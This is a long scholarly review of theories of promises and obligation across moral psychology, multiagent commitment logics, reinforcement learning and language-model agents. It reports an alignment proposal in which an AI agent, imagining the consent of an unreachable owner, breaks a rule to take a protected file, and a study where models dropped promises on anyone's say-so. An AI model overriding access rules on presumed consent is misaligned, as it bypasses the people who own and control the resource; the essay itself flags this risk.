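People who wanted the money to do the most good should have chosen charity, and those who simply cared about strangers with repainted houses should have treated Steve and Carol alike. The preference for Steve makes sense if Hank needs Steve's agreement and therefore owes him a share. Owing Steve a share resembles a directed obligation, even though the two have never spoken.

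The large number of refusals fits a simple rule against touching other people's property. In an earlier study, 360 people judged requests involving various sums and kinds of damage, and nearly 60 percent rejected every request they judged. A third pair of studies, with 727 people in total, described the owner either as reasonable or as so protective of his house that he would probably refuse even a good deal. Fewer people approved of painting the house and sharing the money when he was described as protective. Their judgments depended on what this particular owner would accept, which is closer to Gauthier's bargainers than to Scanlon's test, under which unreasonable objections do not count.

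Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun (2022), in *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments*, found in five experiments with 3,636 people that agreement, consent and mutual interest also strongly influenced decisions with money at stake. So people seem to reason about agreement in some way. But the house-painting studies are about when an imagined agreement excuses someone from a rule. Hank has promised Steve nothing, so these studies don't test whether people keep promises for contractualist reasons.

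### Objections from the commentaries

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that published the theory, followed it in June 2026 with 27 commentaries.

Some critics accept contractualist answers but deny that people reach them by simulating a negotiation. Evolution might instead have given us an intuitive sense of fair terms. The house-painting results don't settle this, because someone could predict that Steve would accept half a million dollars without imagining a negotiation. Mullen and Bauman, in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, add that people are poor at simulating negotiations, partly because they focus too much on their own point of view. For example, a debtor who imagines asking for another week may be too quick to assume that the lender would agree.

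Stanford and Poulin argue in *The difference between street parking and slavery* that the theory leaves out the most distinctive feature of moral experience. We experience moral norms as imposed on us from outside, and we don't feel free to change or ignore them as we could the terms of a bargain. Promises fit this description only in part. B chose to make the promise, and A can cancel it. But they did not negotiate the rule that promises bind, and B can't get out of it by proposing a different one.

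Other critics doubt that bargaining leads to moral results at all. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two scenarios with a "rational" solution of Nash's kind. Over 80 percent considered the solution immoral in one scenario, and "immoral" was the most common answer in the other. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, attribute the problem to conflating Hobbes's tradition with Scanlon's. They argue that when one side is much stronger, self-interest can't explain people's judgments without separate principles of fairness. Levine and colleagues had already conceded part of this, using the example of a worker who accepts terrible conditions for lack of any alternative. Many people think the deal is wrong, but bargaining theory gives no reason to object to it. Levine and colleagues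 suggest that people may get their more equal standards from imagining a bargain over rules for a whole society, in which they might end up on either side.

Kuhlmeier and Dunfield object in *The third axis* that the theory skips an earlier step, finding a reliable partner, without whom a contract isn't useful. Gauthier's condition is a quantitative version of the same point. No matter how fair the terms are, people don't benefit from constraint unless they can tell whom to trust.

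The cognitive scientists Kartik Chandra and Max Kleiman-Weiner ask what form a contract takes in the mind. Without an answer, nobody can say exactly how people store an agreement, combine it with others or notice that it doesn't cover a case. An ordinary computer program is too rigid a model of this. "Smart contracts", agreements written as code that runs automatically, have lost millions of dollars in situations their programmers didn't foresee. Human agreements are often deliberately vague, like the US Constitution's ban on "unreasonable" searches. Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner therefore propose *probabilistic* programs, which combine explicit clauses with estimates of what is uncertain.

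For example, the farmers' agreement might include the clause "B may come a day late if B is at least 95 percent sure that A wouldn't mind." To run this clause as a program, B estimates A's wishes from what B knows. If the estimate is 80 percent, B has to ask or come on time. Such programs could also yield testable predictions, such as when people will replace a growing list of exceptions with a general rule. Because the programs are built from parts, an observer could search the possible ones for the one that best explains how a community behaves. This line of research has no experiments of its own yet, but it addresses a gap, because an agent can't act on "what A would agree to" without a way to represent A's agreement.

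Levine, Chater and colleagues respond to the criticism in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*. They call it constructive, use it to revise the theory, and sort their replies into extensions, challenges and wider applications.

### A proposal for AI systems

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose building the same shortcuts into AI systems. Their argument is that such systems will affect people who want different things, and that terms everyone could accept would keep any one group from imposing its values on the rest. A system would choose between methods, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, by estimating the Nash product of the outcome each would lead to and subtracting the cost of using it. Simulation is then worth its cost only if it is likely to improve the outcome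 by more. (The product needs some care, since two losses also multiply to a positive number.)

They tested a simple version on four language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent needs a protected file on a shared drive, and the collaborator who owns it can't be reached. Following the usual rule gave the right answer in half of the cases, but in the harder half everybody would gain if the agent broke it. Models told to apply rules wrote short answers and did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the most. Models told to judge how unusual and serious the case was before picking a method fell in between on both accuracy and length. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most.

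The researchers labeled the correct answers themselves, by the contractualist standard, so the near-perfect scores show that models can follow the method when told to, but not that the method gives the right answers. The file case also illustrates a risk, because the agent that wants the file also decides what the absent owner would have said. An agent that can reach the owner should ask, because if AI agents share the bias that Mullen and Bauman describe in people, they will too often conclude that the owner would have consented.

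### What an actual agreement adds

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments from imagined consent because a hypothetical contract is not a contract. Even if I would have sold you my horse for $100 yesterday, you can't take it today and leave the money. Scanlon's account of promises avoids this objection because it uses hypothetical agreement only to justify the principle that promises bind, and whether B owes A anything still depends on what B actually said.

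Levine and colleagues give imagined consent a larger role. On their account, a promise holds unless both parties agree to break it, or would agree if they could talk. Suppose A is away when the stranger offers B a net gain of 4 for the day. B could take the work and later give A 3.5 in grain, which would leave both better off than if B had repaid in labor. A would probably have said yes, so B may go. But if A is there and says no, even out of spite, B has to stay, because imagined consent counts only when B can't ask A.

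Release is also hard to explain as part of a bargain. When A says "never mind", A gives up the day's work B owes and gets nothing for it. A bargain for mutual benefit would not include that term, and A can offer it without B's agreement.

Virtual bargaining also doesn't give B a motive to keep the agreement. Levine and colleagues assume that once people have made an agreement, neither can back out alone, as in a market where courts enforce contracts. They leave cases without credible enforcement to future work. But Hume's problem is that B can back out alone. A selfish B could use virtual bargaining to work out that the fair terms are a day's work for a day's work, accept that this is correct, and still stay at home. Imagining a second agreement to keep one's agreements would not help, since B could treat it the same way. Gauthier does offer B a reason to keep the agreement, but only where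 A can see what kind of person B is.

Even if B always follows fair terms, B needs to know what people actually agreed to, as well as what they would have agreed to. Suppose A and C have identical fields and needs, and each would gladly have traded a day's work with B on the same terms. B shook hands with A but never got around to talking to C. B now owes A a day's work and owes C nothing, solely because of the handshake.

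## The view that obligations are explicit records with their own logic

Computer scientists who design systems of interacting software agents often store the obligation created by a handshake like the one between A and B as a record. The record contains the named parties, the terms and the current status, and fixed rules determine which events change the status.

### A commitment and its life cycle

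Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, worked out an influential version. Researchers in artificial intelligence had mostly used "commitment" for an agent's attachment to its own plans. Singh's social commitment is a relation between two agents, a debtor and a creditor, and it can exist whatever either of them believes or intends. A later form, used in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012), has four parts: C(debtor, creditor, condition, content). The farmers' agreement might be

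C(B, A, A brings in B's corn by Monday, B works a day on A's field by Friday).

The table combines Singh's operations with the statuses that later versions added.

| Event | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|
| B makes the promise | Created |
| A brings in the corn by Monday | Detached: B's duty no longer depends on anything |
| Monday passes and A hasn't helped | Expired: B owes nothing |
| B works on A's field by Friday | Discharged |
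| A says "never mind" | Released |
| B withdraws, and the village's rules allow it | Cancelled |
| B's cousin takes over the work | Delegated: the cousin becomes the debtor |
| A passes the claim to C | Assigned: C becomes the creditor |
| Friday passes and B hasn't worked | Violated |

The right party can make most of these changes just by saying so, but B can't discharge the commitment by announcing that the work is done. A note from B saying "I'm not coming" doesn't end the commitment unless the rules let B cancel, so an explicit record avoids the problem that guilt aversion had with release.

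In Singh's original version, one of the four parts was a "context group", such as the village, which supplies the rules and settles disputes. The group can also release a debtor, which lets the model account for excuses like B's broken leg. The creditor needn't be the person who benefits. For example, in Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer. The merchant is the creditor, although the customer gets the package.

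Separate agents usually keep separate copies of the record, which can diverge. Suppose A sends a message releasing B from a debt, and B sets out for A's field before the message arrives. Until it does, B's copy still contains a debt that A's copy doesn't. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) presents rules and message patterns that bring the two copies back into agreement.

### What B owes after missing the deadline

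A list of statuses doesn't settle what follows from a violation. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, studies which conclusions follow from statements about what ought to be. In its standard version, "it ought to be that p" is true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning every course of events in which all goes as it should. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this version fails for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply to people who have already failed in some other duty. Here is his puzzle with the farmers:

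1. B ought to work for A by Friday.
2. It ought to be that if B works by Friday, B gives A no grain.
3. If B doesn't work by Friday, B ought to give A half a unit of grain.
4. B doesn't work by Friday.

These look like the terms of an ordinary agreement that B has broken, but they contradict each other. The first two imply that B ought to give A no grain, because in every ideal world B works on time and gives none. The last two imply that B ought to give A half a unit. We could try to avoid the contradiction by rewriting the third statement as "it ought to be that if B doesn't work by Friday, B gives A half a unit of grain." But that is true only because B works on time in every ideal world, which makes it equally true that "it ought to be that if B doesn't work by Friday, B burns down A's barn."

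One solution is to rank the possible worlds instead of only separating the ideal ones from the rest. In the best worlds, B works on time. In the second-best, B misses Friday but hands over the grain, and in the worst, B does neither. Once B has missed Friday, B ought to do what B does in the best worlds still possible, which is to hand over the grain.

Programmers can get a similar result by making a second commitment conditional on the violation of the first. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) does this in a programming model for software agents. In its main example, a seller's offer creates two commitments to the buyer. Under the first, if the buyer pays in full within five seconds, the seller will ship the goods within five seconds of the payment. Under the second, if the seller violates the first, it will refund the money within two seconds.

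Linked commitments distinguish keeping a promise from breaking it and compensating for the breach. Suppose B had instead promised A "a day's work or half a unit of grain." B would then keep the promise by handing over the grain. Under two linked commitments, B would break the promise to work and make up for it by keeping the promise to hand over grain. The farmers' payoffs are the same in both cases, which is why the theory of efficient breach can treat every promise as if it were a promise either to perform or to pay compensation.

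In traditional deontic logic, "B ought to work" doesn't specify a creditor, so nobody can release B from the obligation. Singh proposes filling this gap by treating an "ought" as a commitment to a whole group. The group can release B from the commitment, but B can't cancel it.

### Promises without obligations

Some computer scientists prefer not to define promises in terms of obligations. Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, define a promise as an intention, real or apparent, that an agent has made known to at least one other agent. Under this definition, an insincere promise is still a promise, and so is the marking on a resistor that gives its resistance as 500 ohms to within 5 percent. They accept that each promise may come with an obligation, possibly an empty one, but deny that the obligation is what makes it a promise.

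Their "promise theory" grew out of CFEngine, a program that lets large numbers of computers in data centers maintain themselves without central control. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) restates the theory's basic rule that an agent can promise only its own behavior. B can't promise that B's cousin will help A, since only the cousin can promise that. The recipient is equally independent, and an offer has an effect only if the recipient promises to accept it.

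Bergstra and Burgess argue that promises are easier to keep consistent than obligations. If B has promised Friday to both A and C, B has all the information needed to notice and fix the clash. Obligations come from many sources, such as laws, customs and other people's demands, and B may have no way to reconcile them. A lawgiver who imposes an obligation also doesn't learn whether the agent intends to comply, and would do better to ask for a promise. They add that computers can't feel ethical responsibility, so it is odd to explain a computer's promises by its obligations.

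These are good reasons for an engineer who needs to predict how a network will behave, but they are less useful to A, who has already spent a day on B's corn. In this theory, B can withdraw a promise by making a second one that conflicts with it, such as "I'm not coming," though B would lose some trust. Burgess also places the risk on the recipient. If a provider breaks a promise, the recipient "only has its own policy to blame" and should have arranged a backup. That is sensible advice for a program that can send the same request to three servers, but A's field is ripe and B is the only neighbor whose own corn is in, so A has no backup to arrange.

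If B's promise gives A no claim, A can rely only on a forecast of what B will do and on B's risk of losing reputation, and B faces no such risk if it is about to leave the district.

### When each waits for the other

Suppose farmers A and B both have ripe fields and either could go first. A promises to work for B if B works for A, and B makes the same promise to A. If neither works, neither has broken a promise. Chopra and colleagues describe the same deadlock between a seller who waits for the money and a buyer who waits for the goods. They don't think it is necessarily a fault, since the agents are free to wait. The buyer might end it by paying first if it trusts the seller or the sum is small.

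Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues (2013), in *Contract agreements via logic*, change what the promises mean by adding a "contractual implication" to the logic. In ordinary logic, "if p then q" and "if q then p" don't together imply either p or q, but two matching contractual implications imply both. In effect, A promises to work for B if B *promises* to work for A, and B's matching promise is enough to meet the condition.

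They also define who is culpable at each moment. A farmer who works before receiving what the agreement requires in return acts on credit. Doing so is prudent if the other farmer must then either return the work or be culpable. A farmer who has a prudent action available and doesn't take it is also culpable.

| A will work once B has | B will work once A has | At fault if nobody has worked | At fault if only A has worked |
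|---|---|---|---|
| worked | worked | Nobody | B |
| promised | worked | A | B |
| promised | promised | Both | B |

In the middle row, A must go first, because B's promise guarantees that B will either work or be at fault. If the agreement also lets B repay A by mending a fence, B could do that without being at fault, and A would never get the help in the field that A wanted. Going first would then no longer be prudent, so A wouldn't be at fault for waiting.

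### Debts that last as long as the exchange

*A Logic for Policy Based Resource Exchanges in Multiagent Systems* (Ceragioli, Degano and colleagues, 2024) combines contractual implication with linear logic, in which a proof must use each resource exactly once. This prevents an agent from fraudulently using one resource to collect two payments. Suppose Alice and Carl have each agreed to give Bob a lemon if Alice gets a kiwi. Bob gives Alice one kiwi and collects a lemon from each of them. Each payment looks fair on its own, but the logic rejects the exchange because it counts the same kiwi twice.

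The logic can also allow debts. Suppose Bob will give Alice two mandarins for a lemon, and Carl will give anyone a lemon for a mandarin. Alice has no fruit, so under the strict rules she can't offer Bob anything. Ceragioli and colleagues relax the rules to let agents give away what they will receive in the same exchange. Carl's lemon then goes to Alice and on to Bob, Bob's two mandarins go to Alice, and she passes one to Carl and keeps the other.

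They propose this for agents who trust one another or have a trusted third party to regulate them. But in the model the exchange happens as a whole or not at all, so Alice can't take the mandarins and leave Carl unpaid. Hume's farmers have a harder problem because B's debt remains unpaid overnight. Singh's commitments can represent that interval by giving the debt a status until B pays it.

### Records in working software

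In Azorus, a software agent can look up its commitments before deciding what to do. For example, a seller can check which commitments it will violate within the next ten seconds unless it ships something. This is hard to do with hand-written rules, since even the small trading example allows 658 complete sequences of sending and receiving messages. A rule like "ship once the money arrives" would make the seller ship even if the payment came too late to bind it. Chopra and colleagues support their design with worked examples, not experiments. Azorus tracks whether a commitment is created, detached, expired, discharged or violated, but it has no separate status for release.

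Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a fuller version with language models. Their records follow a life cycle with nine statuses, including "released" and "violated". An agent that delegates work must also keep monitoring it and step in if it goes wrong. In one test, teams of sixteen GPT-5.4 agents divided up the tools they needed for office-style tasks, so they had to rely on one another. They scored 72.8 out of 100, against 66.5 for the best of ten other ways of organizing the team. Without the life cycle, the score fell to 56.6. A separate score, which covered how well the agents reported and handled failures and how much of the work they completed, fell from 82.8 to 47.8.

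Explicit records can help agents keep track of who is doing what. But the agents shared a goal, and none stood to gain by letting another down. The agent that delegated the work also decided whether it was complete. If A could save money by denying that B had worked, the farmers would need a neutral judge.

### Why would B comply?

The record represents promises and debts better than the payoff-based models do. It identifies the creditor, distinguishes Tuesday's promise to bring the cart from a day's weeding, and lets A release the debtor. It represents gratitude less well, because a favor done without terms leaves no definite return or due date to record.

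A record also gives B no motive to comply. Singh writes that an agent "may act as it pleases", and that its commitments determine only which of its actions comply. Any penalty comes from the context, as when eBay punishes a seller who doesn't ship. Singh deliberately separates what a commitment is from how agents use it, so that people can judge an agent's conduct without knowing how the agent works inside.

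Several researchers have combined such records with games. In the model of Bartoletti and colleagues, each participant prefers certain sequences of events and wins if one of them occurs and everyone is innocent, or if the participant is innocent and someone else is culpable. A contract is an agreement if every participant has a strategy that guarantees a win. For contracts in which no action rules out another, they prove that a contract is an agreement exactly when a corresponding formula is provable in their logic. But the model counts B's default as a win for A only because a judge may later compensate A. Without a judge, A is innocent and still ends with a payoff of −1.

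Ceragioli and colleagues attach values to goods, so an agent can check that an exchange would leave it no worse off. B can use this check to decide whether to make a deal, but not whether to keep one after the corn is harvested.

A simpler connection is to make B lose the amount k from the earlier farmers' game whenever the record shows a violation. The record's rules then determine who is released or excused, so the modeler doesn't have to decide case by case. Something outside the record, such as a court or B's own preferences, still has to set the size of k, and a large enough gain from violating the obligation still outweighs it.

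Nguyen and colleagues use a constraint instead of a penalty. In their formal model, an agent can choose only actions that are consistent with its current responsibilities, however much it would gain from other actions. This is closer to Raz's idea that a promise excludes competing reasons. In practice, the software applies a set of rules, and the violations the researchers describe are steps taken out of order, such as starting work before the parties have agreed on it. These examples do not test the case of an agent that abandons its work halfway through because it has found something better to do.

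## What learning agents must remember and be rewarded for

Chopra et al. and Nguyen et al. decided in advance how their software agents would record a commitment. In reinforcement learning, researchers can leave more for the agents to learn. Two agents that benefit from each other's help might learn to repay it even without a built-in record of debts. Whether they do depends on what they can remember and what earns them reward.

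### Two histories, one state

Researchers usually model such agents with a Markov game. The game has a set of states, and each agent has a set of actions and a reward function. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which in the simplest case depends only on the current state.

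Suppose the state of the farmers' game describes only the fields and the barn. B's corn can be in the barn either because A helped or because the weather stayed good. B owes A a day's work only if A helped, but both histories lead to the same state, so a policy based only on the state must treat them alike.

This affects A's choices too. Suppose B works for A whenever B's own corn is in the barn, and B's corn comes in without help three years out of four. If A helps, A loses 1 and gains 3, for a payoff of 2. If A stays at home, A still gets B's work three years out of four, for an average payoff of 2.25. A selfish A therefore stays at home. If B could tell the two histories apart and worked only after A had helped, A would get 2 from helping and 0 from staying at home.

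The simplest remedy is to add a ledger entry to the state. When A helps B, the entry becomes "B owes A a day", and it stays until B does the work or A waives the debt. The two histories now lead to different states, so B can learn to work in one and rest in the other.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of addition for a related problem, how to treat several people fairly over time. The memory has finitely many possible contents, and a rule computes the next content from the current one, the latest action and the new state. The paper proves that such a memory can track how each person has fared if and only if a finite machine could work this out by reading the history one step at a time. A finite memory can therefore track the chip balance between two farmers, since four chips allow only five balances. It cannot track a tab with no upper limit,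 although no tab can grow forever in a game of limited length.

They also compared explicit memories with a neural network that had to learn what to remember. In one simulation, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and offers it to one of five customers, who aren't always at the counter. The shop earns more reward when it has shared the doughnuts evenly. The network did better than some of the agents with an explicit tally, so an agent can learn to remember without one. But the best method used a tally and the rule for updating it. After each real step, it calculated what would have happened with other tallies and learned from those imagined cases too. Similarly, if B works for A while owing a day, B could also learn what that work would have brought if B had owed nothing.

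Another kind of tally gives events less weight as they age. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) shows that this keeps the memory within fixed limits however long the process runs. B could then clear a debt by waiting, which may suit favors between friends but not a loan due in ten years.

Even an agent with the complete history may misjudge what it owes. A language model in a group chat can read the whole conversation, but *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that smaller models kept promises that the creditor had released, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone told them directly that they could. Nearly all the models also treated a promise as back in force because a bystander said so. Telling the models who has the right to release a promise corrected only some of these errors. Correcting others required information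 about the promise's current status, which an agent can keep in its own ledger.

### A reason to pay

A ledger lets B act on a debt but gives B no reason to repay it. If B's reward doesn't depend on the entry, B will learn to ignore it and avoid the day's work, which would lower its payoff by 1. B might repay to get A's help in later years, to avoid a penalty for breach, or to earn a reward for clearing the debt. Contracts between learning agents can supply the penalty. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), agents instead bind themselves to a joint plan, which takes effect only if all of them commit. The table shows B's payoffs in a year that B knows to be the last.

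| B's possible reason to pay | B works | B stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| A's help in later years | −1 | 0 |
| A penalty of 1.5 for breach | −1 | −1.5 |
| A reward of 1.5 for clearing the debt | 0.5 | 0 |

Either the penalty or the reward is enough to make B do the promised work, but the reward also gives B an incentive to make useless promises. B could gain 0.5 each time it promised A work that A has no use for and then did it. The penalty doesn't create this incentive. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took the penalty approach, using guilt aversion to adjust agents' rewards.

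Both the penalty and the reward depend on the past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no reward based only on the current state, the action and the next state can express certain tasks. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position, and another has the same structure as a debt with a flexible date.

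Suppose B owes A one day's work, on either Monday or Tuesday, and the state shows only which day it is. B may work on Monday and rest on Tuesday, or the other way around. For both plans to earn the maximum reward, working and resting must be equally good on each day. But then B could also earn the maximum by working both days or neither. If the state includes a ledger of debts, Tuesday becomes two states, one in which B still owes the day and one in which B doesn't. Suppose B's reward is −1 for each day of work and 2 for clearing the debt. B's total is then 1 for working one day and 0 for working both or neither.

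Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. They tried it on random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for three other classes of task, including tasks with several objectives.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) combines the ledger and the reward in one device. A reward machine has a fixed number of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and sets the agent's reward in each. In the paper's example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for entering an office if it has already picked up coffee, and nothing if it hasn't. A machine for the farmers could have one state for "nothing owed" and another for "B owes a day". If A said "never mind", the machine would return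 to the first state without a penalty. Like the memories in Alamdari and colleagues' work, it couldn't keep an unlimited count.

### Reciprocity from ordinary rewards

Other researchers have asked whether agents will reciprocate when they are rewarded only with the game's own payoffs. They usually test this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents that treat their partners as fixed parts of the environment tend to end up defecting.

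Jakob Foerster and colleagues found a way around this with LOLA, a method introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). A LOLA agent works out how its own policy will affect its partner's next learning step and chooses the policy that will do best after that step, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains. Two LOLA agents learned to play roughly tit-for-tat, cooperating after the other cooperated and defecting after the other defected. But they didn't have to learn to remember those moves, because the state already contained the moves of the previous round.

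*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) simplified this approach. Its agents become more likely to take mutually beneficial actions if the interaction has gone well so far. The training formula, as stated in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), uses a running total of how much better or worse each past round was for the agent than its average, with older rounds counting less. This total resembles a ledger, but it doesn't record who caused the gains or losses. If A helped B and C did nothing, the formula makes B equally inclined to benefit A and C.

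Agents that shape their partners' learning can have a reason to repay even in the last round of a game, because the partner learns from that round before the next game. This reason exists only if another game follows.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate without building in assumptions about how their partners learn. The agents played 100-round games, half against other learners and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. They could see the history of the current game but not who their partner was, so they learned to recognize a partner's strategy and adapt to it during play.

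This adaptability left them open to extortion, in which one player responds so that cooperation is the other's best choice but keeps the larger share. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation. Agents that knew their partner's identity, or trained only against another learner, ended up defecting against each other.

This is good evidence that agents with a memory can learn to cooperate from ordinary rewards if they meet a variety of partners, but it doesn't show that they would cooperate in a round they knew was the last. Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, which they considered adequate for networks as small as theirs. An agent that counted the rounds and cared only about its own payoff would defect in the hundredth.

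Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (2021), agents on a network learned to look after one another's processing centers for ordinary rewards, though how much they reciprocated varied between runs. But *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models became greedy in every game when they trained together in the ordinary way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one model led another to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, which raised their rewards from 1 each to 5.88 and 2.86. However, the researchers had changed the first model's payoffs so that it did best when both cooperated.

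Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice need a shared record, such as a reputation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), each agent sees whether its own reputation is good or bad and sometimes sees its partner's, and a fixed rule updates both after they play. Here reputation only adds information to the state, so it gives a selfish agent no reason to help in a known last round. Reputation can also change agents' rewards or how they learn. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2025 method, LR2, that scales an agent's rewards by its reputation. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation changes how much weight agents give to different sources of information as they learn.

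### Agents that earn reward by reciprocating

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents together with "imitators". An imitator loses reward when it treats others better or worse than the selfish agent does, measured by how its actions change other agents' expected reward. In groups of five that shared apples or a polluted river, the selfish agent learned to behave well because the imitators soon copied anything harmful it did. When the researchers continued training without the imitators, the selfish agents went back to free-riding. They had learned strategic reciprocation, which would give them no reason to reciprocate in a known last round. The imitators' penalty doesn't depend on future rounds, so they would still have a reason to match a partner's good behavior.

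*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes "Reciprocators", agents that keep an explicit running balance of how much a partner has helped them minus how much they have helped the partner. At each step, a Reciprocator earns an extra reward equal to this balance multiplied by the effect of its current action on the partner. The formula measures help relative to what the partner usually does.

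Suppose each farmer has helped half the time. A's help brings B 3 instead of the expected 1.5, so the balance is 1.5. If B works, B gives A 1.5 more than expected and earns 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If B stays at home, B gives A 1.5 less than expected and loses 2.25. The difference of 4.5 is greater than the effort of 1, so B would work even in the last year. If A had harmed B, the same formula would reward B for taking revenge in the last year.

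Under this measure, if A helps every year, B will eventually come to expect that help, and it will add nothing to the balance. B then owes nothing to its most reliable neighbor. Zhou and colleagues update these expectations slowly, partly to stop partners from manipulating them, but this only delays the problem. They aimed to teach selfish partners to cooperate, and they report success in two test games.

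### Learning what a group expects

An agent that joins a group must learn what its members owe one another. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates this in a Markov game with apple trees and a river. Each obligation has a trigger, an outcome that fulfills it and a deadline. For example, when more than 30 percent of the river is polluted, cleaners have 20 steps to clean it. Farmers have to pay their cleaners in apples. A newcomer assumes that everyone follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests, and it becomes more confident of a rule when it would explain what the others do.

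In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible rules, five of which were in force. Over 13 runs, it accepted 83 percent of the real rules on average, but only 32 percent of the rules it accepted were real. It had the most trouble with the duty to pay the cleaner. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them, and the newcomer often concluded that there was no such duty. Its final confidence in this rule averaged 0.4. Such a learner would make the same mistake about any debt that people find hard to pay.

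Obligations also passed less reliably than prohibitions from one generation of agents to the next. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but groups forgot their obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps. Agents had fewer chances to see anyone fulfill an obligation. Every 10 steps, they also chose again which uncertain rules to follow, so they could abandon an obligation halfway through.

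Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the agents a motive by penalizing them for breaking rules they believe in. The expected penalty is the full penalty multiplied by the agent's confidence in the rule. With a penalty of 2 and a confidence of 0.4, farmer B would expect to lose only 0.8 by staying at home, and so wouldn't work.

In the simulations, the agents use a simpler procedure. Once an obligation they accept comes due, they stop trying to collect apples and plan only how to fulfill it, considering just the effort involved and any prohibitions. This resembles the exclusion of competing reasons that Raz describes, and it would lead B to work in the last year too. But the agents have no way to be released from an obligation.

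### Helping those who seem trustworthy

In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed a "Bayesian Reciprocator", an agent that values another agent's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. It uses neither rules nor debts. In the paper's introductory example, as with the farmers, a donor can give up 1 so that someone else gains 3. If B believes with probability b that A is a Bayesian Reciprocator, B helps when 3b is greater than 1.

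B starts with b at 1/2 and splits the remaining probability equally between A being selfish and A being an altruist who helps everyone. If A helps, B can almost rule out selfishness, and b rises to about 2/3. If A refuses for no good reason, b falls close to zero. B also considers what A believed, so refusing to help someone A believed was a cheat doesn't count against A in the same way.

In simulations of evolution among ten players, Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30 percent of actions were errors. They also did well when no two players met twice, if enough actions were public.

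A Bayesian Reciprocator would repay A in a known last round, because it chooses each action by its value at the time, and b is still 2/3. It is less clear that evolution would preserve this behavior, because the rivals that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe include tit-for-tat and several extortion strategies, but none that cooperates until the last round and then cheats.

B also isn't repaying a debt by working for A. If good weather brought in B's corn and A never had a chance to help, b is still 1/2, and B works for A anyway. If A has helped B, but B has also seen C help somebody else, b is 2/3 for both A and C. B then works for C, who would gain 4 from the help, and leaves A's corn in the field.

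## Whether language-model agents keep promises, and why

Companies now let language models negotiate and act for people. These models usually have no built-in record of debts or reward for settling them, and they learned about promises largely from human writing. Researchers therefore have to test how the models treat promises. A test can show why a model kept a promise only if the different accounts of obligation predict different behavior.

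### Five cases on which the accounts disagree

In each case below, A has brought in B's corn, B has promised a day's work in return, and staying at home would raise B's payoff by 1. The table assumes that guilt, the dislike of breaking promises and the contract's penalty would each outweigh that gain where it applies. The last column, on contractualism, shows what B owes, because the theory explains little about what would motivate B to do it.

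| | Repeated play | Enforcement | Guilt | Cost of breaking one's word | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B knows this is the last round | Breaks the promise | Keeps it, if a court can still reach B | Keeps it, if A expected the work | Keeps it | Owes the work |
| Nobody will ever learn of the breach | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it, if A expected the work | Keeps it | Owes the work |
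| A never believed the promise or relied on it | Keeps it, if a breach would hurt B's record | Keeps it, if the penalty still applies | Breaks it | Keeps it | Disputed |
| A says "never mind" | Stays at home | Stays at home | Depends on whether A's earlier or present expectation counts | Stays at home only if the model has a rule for release | Owes nothing |
| A is too ill to farm again and can't punish B | Breaks it, unless others would punish B | Keeps it, if the court acts without A | Keeps it, if A expected the work | Keeps it | Owes the work |

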